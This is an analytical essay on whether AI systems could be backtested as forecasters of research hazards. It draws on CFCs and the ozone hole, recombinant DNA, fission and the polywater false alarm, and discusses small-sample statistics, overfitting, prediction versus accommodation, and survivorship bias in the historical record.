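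The models predicted most of the damage at a height of about 40 kilometres, where there is relatively little ozone. Stolarski says the resulting decline in total ozone should still have been too small to detect in the mid-1980s. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay in October, the southern spring, had fallen by 40%. Average October readings had dropped from over 300 units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Rowland calls this the greatest surprise in the story.

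The models had left out reactions on ice clouds that form in the Antarctic winter. These reactions convert chlorine into forms that attack ozone when the sun returns. Molina and Rowland had noted in 1974 that scientists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine reacts with particles in the stratosphere. The groups of 1975 agreed with one another partly because they had all left out these reactions, so a forecaster who took their agreement as a measure of accuracy would have been far too confident.

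This complicates the scoring. A model with a 1975 cutoff that gave a 90% chance of significant ozone loss would rightly receive a good score. A careful reader of the same literature might have given only a 2% chance that ozone over some part of the world would fall by a third within ten years, almost entirely to allow for the possibility that the atmospheric models were missing something. That forecast would receive a penalty of 0.96, but it would have been reasonable, as a low forecast for fission would have been in 1935.

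In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. According to Porter, they agreed to freeze their use of the two main CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989, cut it by 20% in 1993–94 and halve it by the end of the 1990s. In the same weeks, scientists in the Antarctic were measuring rising ClO and falling ozone, and the two changes matched in fine detail. The governments signed before the scientists had finished analysing those results.

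Most of the damage that CFCs could have done therefore never happened, so this too is a case of averted harm. CFCs can still be labeled a hazard, however, because some of the harm did occur and scientists have measured each step of the mechanism, which lets them calculate what continued production would have done. With recombinant DNA, by contrast, nobody ever observed the first step in the feared chain of events.

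### What a review of the original research would have asked

A committee reviewing Midgley's refrigerant in 1930 would have asked whether the gas burned and whether it poisoned people. CFCs pass both tests because they are so unreactive, which is largely why industry chose them, according to Physics Today. The same property let them survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. If the committee had compared the new gas with ammonia, it would have approved it, and rightly so on the evidence of 1930, since leaking refrigerators were already killing people.

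The biologists of 1974 had an easier task. The danger they feared lay in experiments that were about to begin, and a few hundred people who mostly depended on the same funders could agree to stop. But Baltimore told Grace that the participants at Asilomar spent little time on dangers more than about five years away. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, complained that they considered the experiments scientists wanted to do and ignored what companies might later do with the technique. If the harm from recombinant DNA had come from a popular product thirty years later, as it did with CFCs, the participants would probably have missed it.

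A hazard forecaster built to review research proposals will probably have the same weakness. It might do well on laboratory accidents but badly on slow damage from mass use, because proposals don't describe that use. One remedy is to repeat the forecast as circumstances change. For example, a rule could require a new forecast whenever annual production of a new gas passes, say, 10,000 tons, and the forecaster would be asked Rowland's question of where the gas goes. In a backtest, the tester could put that question to models with cutoffs in 1930, 1955 and 1972 and give each one the production figures of its time.

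The deadline must also be chosen carefully. With the thirty-year deadline suggested earlier, a forecast made in 1930 would be scored in 1960, when CFCs had done no visible damage. The tester would have to record them as harmless, and a model that had correctly predicted the loss of ozone would score worse than one that had predicted nothing. Sixty years would be long enough to include the ozone hole, but a sixty-year forecast made in 1973 about recombinant DNA can't be scored until 2033.

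## How much a few famous cases can show

Suppose a hazard forecaster with no hindsight warns about fission, recombinant DNA and CFCs, and all three warnings count as hits. If the forecaster would catch a fraction *p* of all dangerous lines of research, the chance of three hits in three cases is *p*³. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 37%, so three hits rule out, with 95% confidence, only hit rates below about 37%. A forecaster that misses half of all dangers would still get three hits one time in eight.

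Even counting three cases is generous, because scientists still dispute the label for recombinant DNA. Excluding it would leave two hits in two cases and lower the bound to 22%.

A forecaster that always warns also scores three out of three, so the tester needs control cases. By the same arithmetic, if the false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* controls is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Cases, all judged correctly | If all are hazards, the hit rate is at least | If all are controls, the false-alarm rate is at most |
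|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 300 | 99% | 1% |

These bounds apply only to a perfect record. One miss among twenty hazards lowers the bound from 86% to 78%, and one false alarm raises the number of controls needed for the 1% bound from about 300 to about 470.

When dangerous research is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones, even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose one line of research in 200 is dangerous and a forecaster catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Roughly a third of its alarms are correct if its false-alarm rate is 1%, but only 3% are correct if the rate is 14%. A test on twenty harmless controls can't rule out a rate of 14%, even if the forecaster raises no false alarms.

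A forecaster who gives a harmless line of research a 1% chance of harm hasn't necessarily made a mistake, so the tester has to decide what counts as an alarm. Checking such small probabilities takes many cases. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 300 lines, there is still a 5% chance that none of them leads to harm. It therefore takes about 300 harmless outcomes to get good evidence that 1% was too high.

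Adding controls makes it easier to rule out luck, even with only a few hazards. Someone who ranked three hazards and three controls at random would put all the hazards on top one time in 20. With three hazards and 97 controls, the chance falls to one in 161,700. A forecaster that managed this without leakage would almost certainly not be guessing. But three hazards would still provide little evidence of how many of the next hundred it would catch.

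### What Ord and Yudkowsky draw from failed forecasts

All these bounds are based on the assumption that the cases are a random sample of the hazards we care about. Famous cases aren't a random sample, and writers on technological risk have debated how much they can show.

In *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, Toby Ord argues that when leading scientists confidently dismiss a technology, people should doubt that it will arrive but shouldn't stake their survival on the scientists being right. He gives three examples. Rutherford called the idea of atomic power "moonshine", Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, two years before the brothers flew.

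Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the same examples to argue more broadly that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who will build them. He thinks that "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", and that not seeing how feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. Newspapers of the time contained signs of what was coming, but readers didn't know which items were the signs. Yudkowsky concludes that people can rarely forecast timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead, though they can sometimes say useful things about what a development would lead to, whenever it came. On this view, the danger question may be easier than the discovery question.

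Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting*, agrees with much of this but thinks the examples support it less clearly than they seem to. Rutherford's dismissal annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to release atomic energy, so it helped lead to the discovery that proved Rutherford wrong. Ord mentions in a footnote that Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. Fermi's estimate of ten percent may have been well calibrated. We know of Wright's forecast from a speech he gave in 1908, and it could be an embellished memory or a remark made in frustration. Retellings tend to leave out such details. For instance, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* lists Fermi's "remote possibility" among its highlights without the ten percent figure.

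Aird objects mainly to how the examples were chosen. Ord and Yudkowsky probably looked for failures, or remembered the ones that suited their argument. Suppose experts have made 10,000 forecasts about technology. If 99% were right, there would still be 100 failures, and if 1% were right, there would be 9,900. Anyone looking for four failures would find them either way, so finding them is hardly evidence about how often experts are wrong. But if four forecasts were drawn at random, the chance that all four were failures would be about 96% if experts were right 1% of the time, and one in 100 million if they were right 99% of the time.

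Some readers of Aird's post weren't persuaded. One replied that the Rutherford story makes expert forecasts look worse, because if a dismissal provokes someone to make the discovery, the forecast will be wrong in the cases that matter. Another argued that an expert who says "remote" and means 10% misleads the public about as badly as one who is mistaken. A third pointed out that hand-picked examples can still establish a minimum rate of surprises if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only about 100 technologies as important as aircraft and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of such technologies were surprises.

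The readers are right that a few cases can show what is possible, and Aird is right that they can't establish how often it happens. Both points apply to a backtest. One clean success on fission would show that a forecaster can sometimes see such a danger coming, which is worth knowing, but a funder couldn't use it to estimate how often to expect a warning.

### Why famous disasters are an odd sample

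Disasters become famous partly because nobody prevented them. If a chemist in 1925 noticed that a promising compound was poisonous and dropped it, there was no disaster and probably no book about it. Famous cases therefore overrepresent dangers that experts missed, or saw and couldn't stop. A model that beats the experts of the time on these cases may only be better than them on cases where they did unusually badly.

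The archives' bias towards what later mattered adds to the problem, as do the tester's own aims. Someone who hopes to show that AI can foresee hazards will prefer CFCs, where most of the facts were in print, while a doubter will prefer fission, where the best clues were never published in journals.

One remedy is to score a complete list of forecasts made for some other purpose. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) covers a list of 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. A panel of eight experts judged about 45% of them accurate. The forecast that businesses would use computers pervasively was among the best, and the forecast of human hibernation was among the worst. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, so they seem to have been badly overconfident.

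If those 100 forecasts were a random sample of what the two men could have predicted, 45 successes would put a lower bound of about 37% on their accuracy. Three successes in three forecasts would give the same bound, so a perfect record on a tiny sample can guarantee no more accuracy than a mediocre record on a larger one.

Muehlhauser finds it hard to say whether 45% is good. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so there is no baseline, and many of the forecasts were vague.

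Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, chose forecasters for their fame as science fiction writers, not for their accuracy. He took the "Big Three" of the mid-century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and researchers searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions. Among predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. One reader suspected that some selection for accuracy remained, because writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly may have been less likely to become classic authors.

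Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide "electronic brain" would control all aircraft, and the researchers marked this as correct. After a reader objected, the person who had collected the data agreed to change the label to ambiguous. One such change makes little difference among hundreds of predictions, but it can change a conclusion drawn from three cases.

### Prompts fitted to the answers

Developers rarely test a system only once. They write a prompt, find that the model misses CFCs, reword the prompt and try again. They may also adjust the scaffold, the software around a model that splits a task into steps and selects what the model reads. They keep the changes that improve the score on the cases they already have. The result is overfitting, in which a system does well on those cases for reasons that don't carry over to others.

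A system can get a perfect score on a few cases by luck. One that warns at random half the time has a one in eight chance of catching all three famous hazards. If a developer tries twenty such versions, the chance that at least one catches all three is 93%. Adding three controls that the system must also get right lowers that chance to 27%. If the developer instead picks one version and tests it on twenty cases never used before, its chance of a perfect score by luck is about one in a million.

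Real prompts overfit in a less obvious way, because the developer knows the answers. Rowland's question about where a gas eventually goes would be a sensible addition to any hazard forecaster's instructions, but a developer who adds it after reading about CFCs can't count a correct forecast about CFCs as a success. Similarly, an instruction to look for reactions that set off more of themselves contains nearly the whole idea of the atomic bomb, so a developer who adds it after reading about the bomb can't count that case either.

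More elaborate systems can also do worse than simple ones on new cases. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tried to forecast jumps in the performance of electronic components, such as the speed of memory chips. Their simple model used four facts about a component's past progress. A second model added twenty predictors, including the number of products on the market and the competition between manufacturers. Both models trained on earlier years to predict later ones. They made 2,393 forecasts, and 262 of the jumps occurred.

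The extra predictors made the forecasts worse, raising the Brier score from 0.0980 to 0.1048. The larger model also ranked outcomes less well in 15 of the 19 test years. When the larger model gave probabilities between 20% and 30%, the jumps happened only 11% of the time. Always answering 10.9%, the overall rate, would have scored 0.0975 and beaten both models, though nobody could have known that rate beforehand. The extra predictors may have contained little useful information, and the model probably fitted some of their noise. If a model can fit noise even with thousands of forecasts, a developer adjusting a prompt on three cases should expect the same problem.

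### Keeping some cases back

The usual protection is a held-out set, which is a group of cases that the developer never sees before the final test. Famous hazards can't serve, since every developer knows about Hiroshima. They are better used for practice, while less familiar cases supply the score. A fair procedure might look like this:

1. A separate group writes a rule for choosing cases, such as every new industrial chemical that a given journal reported in certain years, and draws from that list at random.
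2. The group writes the questions, the labels, the deadlines and the causal steps for grading explanations, and lets historians challenge them.
3. The group publishes the threshold for an alarm and the method of scoring.
4. The developer hands over a finished system, which then answers every question without further changes.
5. The group publishes all the results, including those of systems that did badly.

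A held-out set becomes a practice set once the developer sees the score, changes the prompt and tests on it again. To avoid this, the group could divide 100 cases into five batches and retire each batch after one test, but each test would then have only 20 cases and therefore wider bounds.

The procedure also doesn't prevent hindsight, because a modern model may recall the held-out cases even if its developer has never heard of them.

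### Polywater, a false alarm

Test sets also need cases in which experts raised an alarm and were wrong. One of the best concerns water.

In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin studied a liquid that formed when water vapour condensed in very fine glass tubes. It was thicker and denser than ordinary water and froze at a lower temperature. *Polywater* (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972) recounts that he detected no impurities and concluded that the liquid was a new form of pure water. In 1969 the American chemist E. R. Lippincott and others argued from its spectrum that its molecules had joined into long chains, and called it polywater.

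That October, the physicist Frank Donahoe wrote to *Nature* that he regarded polywater as "the most dangerous material on earth" (quoted in Freethought Blogs' *The curious history of polywater*, 2021). According to Time's *Science Unnatural Water*, he feared that if it escaped, it might feed on natural water, spread and end all life, leaving the earth like Venus. Lippincott thought the danger was slight.

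This forecast has also changed in retelling. Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* includes the word "potentially" in Donahoe's sentence and attributes the comparison with Venus to a different scientist. A tester scoring the warning should work from the original letter, because "potentially" makes the warning less confident.

In 1970 the chemist Joel Hildebrand made a good argument against the danger. If silica, the main ingredient of glass and sand, helped polywater to form, it was hard to see why any ordinary water was left after the two had been in contact for millions of years. Rutherford and Frisch had used the same kind of argument against atomic explosions and had been wrong. But a bomb needs an arrangement of uranium that nature doesn't normally provide, whereas polywater supposedly needed only water and something like quartz. A forecaster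 therefore has to check whether the necessary conditions have already occurred in nature before it trusts or dismisses an argument from the age of the planet.

Chemists soon found that the liquid was contaminated. Manning and colleagues concluded that it was mainly a solution of silicic acid dissolved from the glass. Other groups found sodium and boron in their samples, and one noticed that the liquid's spectrum resembled that of human sweat. *Anomalous water* (Physics Today, 1973) reported that Deryagin himself had accepted that impurities explained the results.

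Polywater is a good control because its label is clear. The substance never existed, so precautions can't have prevented a disaster. Polywater would also catch a system overfitted to fission, because an instruction to watch for anything that makes more of itself would produce a strong false warning. The tester would have to set the cutoff before October 1969 so that the model couldn't repeat Donahoe's warning.

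The polywater case mostly tests whether the forecaster doubts a reported discovery. Suppose a forecaster in 1969 had given polywater a 20% chance of being real and a 1% chance of spreading if it was, or 0.2% overall. That might have been too high, given Hildebrand's argument. But American and British laboratories together had little more than a thimbleful, so it would have been easy to keep it sealed until someone had tested it. Donahoe's advice may therefore have been reasonable, even though the danger he warned of wasn't real.

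### Finding more cases

False alarms as memorable as polywater are rare, and people remember them for being absurd. Most harmless research never alarmed anybody, so the tester also needs unremarkable papers as controls. These are easy to get by drawing papers at random from the journal that published a dangerous result, in the same year. A hundred such papers for each of the three famous cases would supply the 300 controls needed for the 1% bound. The tester would still have to check what each paper led to, because if one line of research in 200 is dangerous, one or two of the 300 are probably hazards themselves.

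Random papers can be too easy to tell apart from hazardous ones, since a forecaster doesn't need much skill to see that a survey of beetles is safer than an experiment on uranium. For a harder test, the tester could match each hazard with harmless work from the same field, such as other studies in 1938 of elements under neutron bombardment. This is a better way to test whether the forecaster recognizes more than the topic. Random papers are still better for estimating how many false alarms a funder would get in practice, so scores from the two sets shouldn't be combined.

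The tester could also include less severe harms. Few lines of research have killed 10,000 people, but many have injured workers, poisoned patients or led governments to ban a product. Radium paint, which sickened watch-dial painters, and thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, would both count. There could be hundreds of such cases. But most of them are poisonings, which can appear within months and affect the people who handle or take the substance. A model could learn to predict poisonings very well and still miss a gas that harms nobody until it reaches the ozone layer. Results on small hazards would be more convincing if the tester reported them by type of mechanism and checked whether skill at one type correlated with skill at the others.

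The tester can also ask about intermediate technical steps. As well as asking whether fission will lead to a weapon, the tester can ask whether it releases neutrons, how many, and whether ordinary uranium can sustain a chain reaction. Ten questions about each of three cases make thirty, but answers within a case tend to be right or wrong together. As a rough guide, *m* questions per case with a correlation of *r* between their results are worth *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.3, each case is worth 2.7 independent questions, so the three cases together are worth about eight, compared with three if the tester asked one question per case. These technical questions also have clear correct answers, but they test only forecasts of the science and leave out what governments and companies would do with it.

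Famous cases can be connected. Thomas Midgley developed leaded petrol and later announced the CFC refrigerants, both while working for General Motors. Counting the two as independent tests would exaggerate the evidence, since a forecaster might get both right just by distrusting the company.

### Thousands of cases, but no harm

Researchers have recently built backtests large enough to avoid most of these statistical problems. None of them scores harm.

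In *The Scientific Contribution Graph*, Jansen (2026) used a language model to extract 6 million contributions from 655,000 papers and record which ones built on which. From these he made 2,000 problems, each based on a technology published between 2021 and 2025. The model being tested has to rank 100 earlier contributions so that the ones the technology was built on come first. If the technology were the transformer, for example, attention mechanisms should rank near the top.

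The score is mean average precision. The tester calculates, for each correct item, what share of the list down to that point is correct, then averages these shares. If a problem has two correct items and the model ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 2/4, and the problem's score is 0.75. Random ranking averages 0.12. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.48 on the 205 problems from after its stated cutoff and 0.53 on those from before it. Jansen thinks some of the difference may come from the papers being in the model's training data, though knowledge that goes out of date could also contribute.

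This is evidence that models can connect a technology with what it requires, and it rests on 205 problems rather than three. But the test runs in the opposite direction from hazard forecasting. The models are given the new technology and have to identify what was needed to make it, whereas a hazard forecaster starts with the research and has to work out what it could lead to. The collection also began with papers on language processing, a field where few contributions could cause mass casualties in any obvious way.

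Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) do look forward in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, where they try to predict which technology codes will appear together on a patent for the first time. Patent offices give each patent one or more of these codes to show which technologies it uses. The researchers trained a small language model to treat each code as a word, then measured how similar the language around two codes had become. In 2006, pairs that would first combine in 2023 were already more similar on average than random pairs. The signal came from thousands of patents, and the researchers couldn't trace it to any one inventor.

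In a test on patents from 2024, the method made its predictions using only earlier patents. Given a randomly chosen pair that became a significant new combination and a randomly chosen pair that didn't, it ranks the first above the second about 94% of the time.

That is impressive, but it wouldn't give a safety reviewer a usable list. The 7,200 codes form about 26 million possible pairs. If a new combination outranks 94% of the others on average, around 1.5 million pairs still rank above it, and the researchers counted at most 0.005% of the candidates, or roughly 1,300, as significant new combinations. The codes are also broad, so the method can't detect an invention that combines two techniques under the same code. Even when the method correctly predicts that two technologies will be combined, a reviewer can't tell from the prediction whether the result will be a better battery or a new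 poison.

The two tests are therefore mostly about the discovery question. Someone could adapt them by taking a random sample of the technologies and checking which later caused harm. Jansen's technologies are too recent, because a thirty-year deadline for work published in 2021 falls in 2051. The patents go back to 1980, so the earliest are old enough, and computers could do much of the sorting, since Jansen's system processes a paper for about ten cents.

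Deciding what harm each technology caused would take much more work. If one technology in 200 is dangerous, a sample of 2,000 would contain about ten hazards, and catching all ten would set a lower bound of 74% on the hit rate. Raising that bound to 95% would require catching 59 out of 59 hazards, so someone would have to trace the consequences of nearly 12,000 technologies over thirty years.

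## What success on past discoveries says about unprecedented science

Suppose someone traced those 12,000 technologies, and a forecaster with no hindsight caught every dangerous one. A virologist whose experiment it now warned against could still ask what refrigerants and uranium have to do with viruses. To get from "it foresaw past hazards" to "trust it on new ones", people have to assume that:

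- the system they consult resembles the one that took the test;
- new hazards resemble old ones in whatever respects the forecaster relied on;
- the forecaster can read whatever it needs to know to foresee the new hazard.

If a funder gave each assumption an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be only about 50%.

### The model that passes isn't the model people consult

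A clean test needs a model trained on no text about the outcomes, but the model a funder consults has been trained on text about all of them. This difference would remain even if today's vintage models, which are much weaker, became as capable as modern ones. The training data of a model with a 1938 cutoff includes nothing about Hiroshima, thalidomide or the ozone hole. Training on those cases might help a modern model identify the next long-lived pollutant sooner, or it might make the model flag every stable gas as a possible hazard like CFCs. The test can't show which, because it excludes those cases from the training data. The vintage model's hit rate and false-alarm rate therefore don't carry over to the modern model.

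The prompts, searches and further training that turn a raw language model into a forecaster might carry over to unprecedented science. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans presents testing such methods as one of the main reasons to build vintage models. Suppose one method asks only for the probability of harm, and another first asks where the product will end up and who will use it. If the second does better with models whose training data ends in 1900, 1930, 1960 and 1990, supporters can argue that its advantage doesn't depend on the period and will probably hold in 2026 too.

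This is a good reply, but it supports a ranking of methods and gives little evidence of how well the best one works. The better method could do better at every cutoff and still miss most dangers. The ranking may also depend on the model's ability. A checklist that helps a weak model could hold back a strong one that would have generated better questions on its own. Testers could check this by running both methods on small and large models at each cutoff. If the checklist's advantage shrinks from ten points to six to two as the models grow, nobody should expect it to help a model a hundred times larger.

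Evans also suggests training one modern model on everything, with a date on every document, so that a user could ask it to answer as of 1938 or as of today. The same model could then be tested on past discoveries and consulted about current research, but its training data would include accounts of Hiroshima. Evans sees this as a complement to vintage models. A method that did well on both kinds of model would be more convincing than one that did well on only one, because vintage models are limited mainly by weakness and models trained on everything mainly by hindsight.

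### When a known outcome counts as a prediction

Philosophers have long argued about whether a theory gets more support from predicting facts than from being built to fit known ones, which is called accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought a theory couldn't predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the "ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later suggested that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have independent grounds for it, and that those grounds, rather than the timing, make it stronger.

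Many philosophers hold that a theory can predict a fact that was already known, provided nobody used the fact to construct the theory. This standard is called "use-novelty". Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, but the philosopher Elie Zahar argued that the drift still supported the theory because Einstein hadn't used the drift in constructing it. A backtest can contain predictions only under a standard like this, because its outcomes are already known. By this standard, a clean vintage model's forecast of a fission weapon is a prediction, but a modern model's isn't, because training adjusted its parameters to fit text about Hiroshima. The modern model's forecast is accommodation, as is success on cases that a developer used to adjust the prompt.

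Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defends the view that predicted facts give stronger support. His best-known argument compares two people who predict a coin toss. One watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next will be heads. The other writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Their lists are identical, but most people would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher argues that this is because the 99 successes are evidence of a reliable method. The chance of guessing them all is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so even someone who initially saw only a one-in-a-billion chance that anybody could predict coin tosses should now believe that this person can.

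A backtest has the same logic as Maher's coin tosses, though with far fewer predictions. A forecast of the atomic bomb is now useful only as evidence about the method that produced it. But Maher's hundredth toss uses the same coin as the other 99. If someone swaps the coin before the last toss, the value of the record depends on how the method works, and we may not be able to learn that from the record alone.

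A success can still count as evidence even if it isn't a true prediction. Colin Howson illustrated this with an urn of black and white tickets. If someone draws a large number of tickets, finds that 30% are black, and proposes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, the data support the hypothesis well even though it was made to fit them. Howson was answering the philosopher Ronald Giere, who argued that facts used to build a hypothesis can't support it because they never had a chance to refute it. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, reports that the view Giere defended is no longer under consideration. It recommends that when nobody can tell whether a success was prediction or accommodation, we presume accommodation and give it the lesser credit. That seems a sensible rule for backtests of a model whose training data outsiders can't inspect.

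Howson's example works because we know how the tickets were drawn and that they all came from the urn in question. Nobody knows anything comparable about how research hazards arise.

### Two errors that cancel

Climate scientists have a similar problem, because they check their models against past climates and then use them to predict the effects of more carbon dioxide than any instrument has recorded in the atmosphere. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify such a model. Only closed systems, such as mathematical proofs, can be verified, and a model of the climate or of groundwater always depends on quantities that people have measured incompletely. This mattered for policy because officials wanted "validated" models to show that nuclear waste would stay safely buried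 for a very long time.

According to Oreskes and colleagues, a model that fits the past can fail later in several ways. A small input error may have no visible effect over the decades with records but a large effect over a much longer period. Conditions may change. The model may also have been wrong all along, with two errors that happened to cancel out.

Errors about whether something is possible and whether anyone will build it can cancel out, which is a serious risk for hazard forecasts. Two forecasters in early 1939 might both give a 16% chance of an atomic bomb. One puts the chance that a bomb is technically possible at 40%, and the chance that somebody builds it if so at 40%. The other says 80% and 20%. They would get the same score on the bomb and on any similar project that only a rich government could afford. But for a weapon that is just as hard to get working and so cheap that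 someone is certain to build it if it is possible, their forecasts would be 40% and 80%. The tester can reduce this problem by scoring the two steps separately, but only where both answers are known from history.

Defenders of climate models can reply that the models are based on laws, such as the conservation of energy, that physicists have tested in many other settings and that will still hold in a warmer world. Oreskes and colleagues leave room for this reply, since they think a model is more likely to be sound when its successes are more numerous and varied. They object only to treating successes, however many, as proof.

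Hazard forecasting depends partly on physical laws that don't change. Chlorine atoms destroy ozone in any century, so a forecaster that gets the chemical steps right in 1930, 1955 and 1972 will probably get them right in 2026. No comparable law determines whether a company will sell billions of a product or whether a government will fund a bomb. A good record on physical steps therefore deserves more trust in new cases than an equally good record on human decisions.

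### A model that predicted orbits without finding gravity

Mercury and the coin tosses suggest that what matters is how a forecaster gets its answers. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that accuracy can be a badly misleading guide to this. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

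Johannes Kepler could also predict planets well, by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton found the force that produces the ellipses, and it also explained much that Kepler's rules didn't cover. To see whether the model resembled Kepler or Newton, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that already relied on Newton's law should have been able to do this easily. They then used a program to search for a simple formula that described the model's answers. In the correct formula, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different, incorrect formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities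 yielded the correct law every time.

They found something similar in the board game Othello. Models that nearly always chose legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but accurately enough to work out which moves were legal. The models had learned what their training rewarded. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says Newton offered "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks".

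A hazard forecaster could resemble Kepler in this way. It might have learned that new industrial chemicals are often poisonous and that armies pay for explosives. Those patterns could let it do well on a century of cases even if it couldn't infer anything about a new kind of danger.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure was largely due to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and in an untrained model neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two random words. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors. Their model fitted ellipses when given the last 100 positions, but when they gave it only the last two, they could read the gravitational force almost perfectly from its internal activity. A general-purpose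 design can therefore find the mechanism if its builders stop it from relying on long histories.

The version that fitted ellipses made the more accurate predictions, because it used a long history, which reduces the effect of noise. Testers who scored the two versions on accuracy would therefore have picked the one that hadn't found the force. Liu and colleagues expect the other version to do better in situations unlike its training, but they describe this as speculation.

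These were small models trained only on coordinates, whereas modern language models have Newton's laws in their training data. But training on known laws doesn't guarantee that a model can find new ones. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested fourteen language models on finding the law behind a set of data. In a task about how gold nuclei capture neutrons, the model with the closest fit added a peak that wasn't in the data and scored zero for scientific validity. In a task about the structure of the proton, seven models proposed fully valid laws that scored zero for fit. In a task about how solutions absorb light, all fourteen recovered the published form of the law, but none found the full law hidden in the data.

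None of this shows that AI systems can't find mechanisms. In May 2026, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior researcher on the orbital study, calls this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions, though it built on ideas already in the literature (quoted in Zhang 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*). He would judge AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as by accuracy.

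Testers of hazard forecasts could borrow the orbital study's method. After a forecaster has assessed CFCs, they could describe a few invented gases, state how long each survives in the air, and ask the forecaster to estimate the lifetimes of ten more. It should do well if it has worked out why CFCs reach the ozone layer, but it would have little basis for its estimates if it has only associated refrigerants with harm.

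### The disasters nobody lived to record

A backtest can include only discoveries that someone survived to record. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Ćirković quotes him in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, defining a black ball as a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

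Suppose a forecaster identifies 90% of the hazards that civilisation survives and none of those that would end it. It will score about 90% in a backtest, however many cases the tester collects, because past cases include only the first kind. Training on history could even make such a forecaster worse. Every past warning that a discovery would end civilisation was a false alarm, like the one about polywater, so a forecaster scores best on those cases by always answering 0%. A developer who adjusts a system to improve its score will push it towards that answer.

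Philosophers disagree about how strongly humanity's survival so far supports the view that black balls are rare. If 1% of major inventions were black balls, a civilisation would survive 300 major inventions only about 5% of the time, so our survival seems to suggest that the share is lower. But only surviving civilisations can check their record, and they will always find no black balls in it, whether the true share is 1% or one in a million.

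Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, finds a weakness in the related argument that if a catastrophe were easy to cause, it would already have happened by accident. People have used this argument to dismiss ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes all the water it touches. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements have occurred by chance in billions of years, and someone who understood water well wouldn't search them at random. So the argument from the age of the planet, which led to the right conclusion about polywater, is a weaker reason to dismiss anything that researchers deliberately look for.

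Nielsen also imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium, each grain coated with a thin layer of oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then someone ignites the sand with a little oxygen and a strong spark. The magnesium burns hot enough to pull more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide, so the fire spreads across the sands. A warning would have sounded absurd until the inhabitants understood the chemistry, and once they did, anyone could have started the fire. A forecaster could have passed every backtest the inhabitants were able to build and still have missed this hazard.

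Experience with old hazards can also make a forecaster too confident about new ones. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, the most senior US military officer at the end of the Second World War, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. Speaking as an expert in explosives, he said the atomic bomb would never go off.

Ćirković doubts that the urn is a good model, because technologies don't come up at random. Engineers develop each one from neighbouring technologies in steps they can explain. It should therefore be possible to map technologies, including some that nobody has built, and mark the dangerous regions in advance. If that is right, new hazards resemble old ones because people assemble both from existing parts, and a method that traced those connections in the past should still work.

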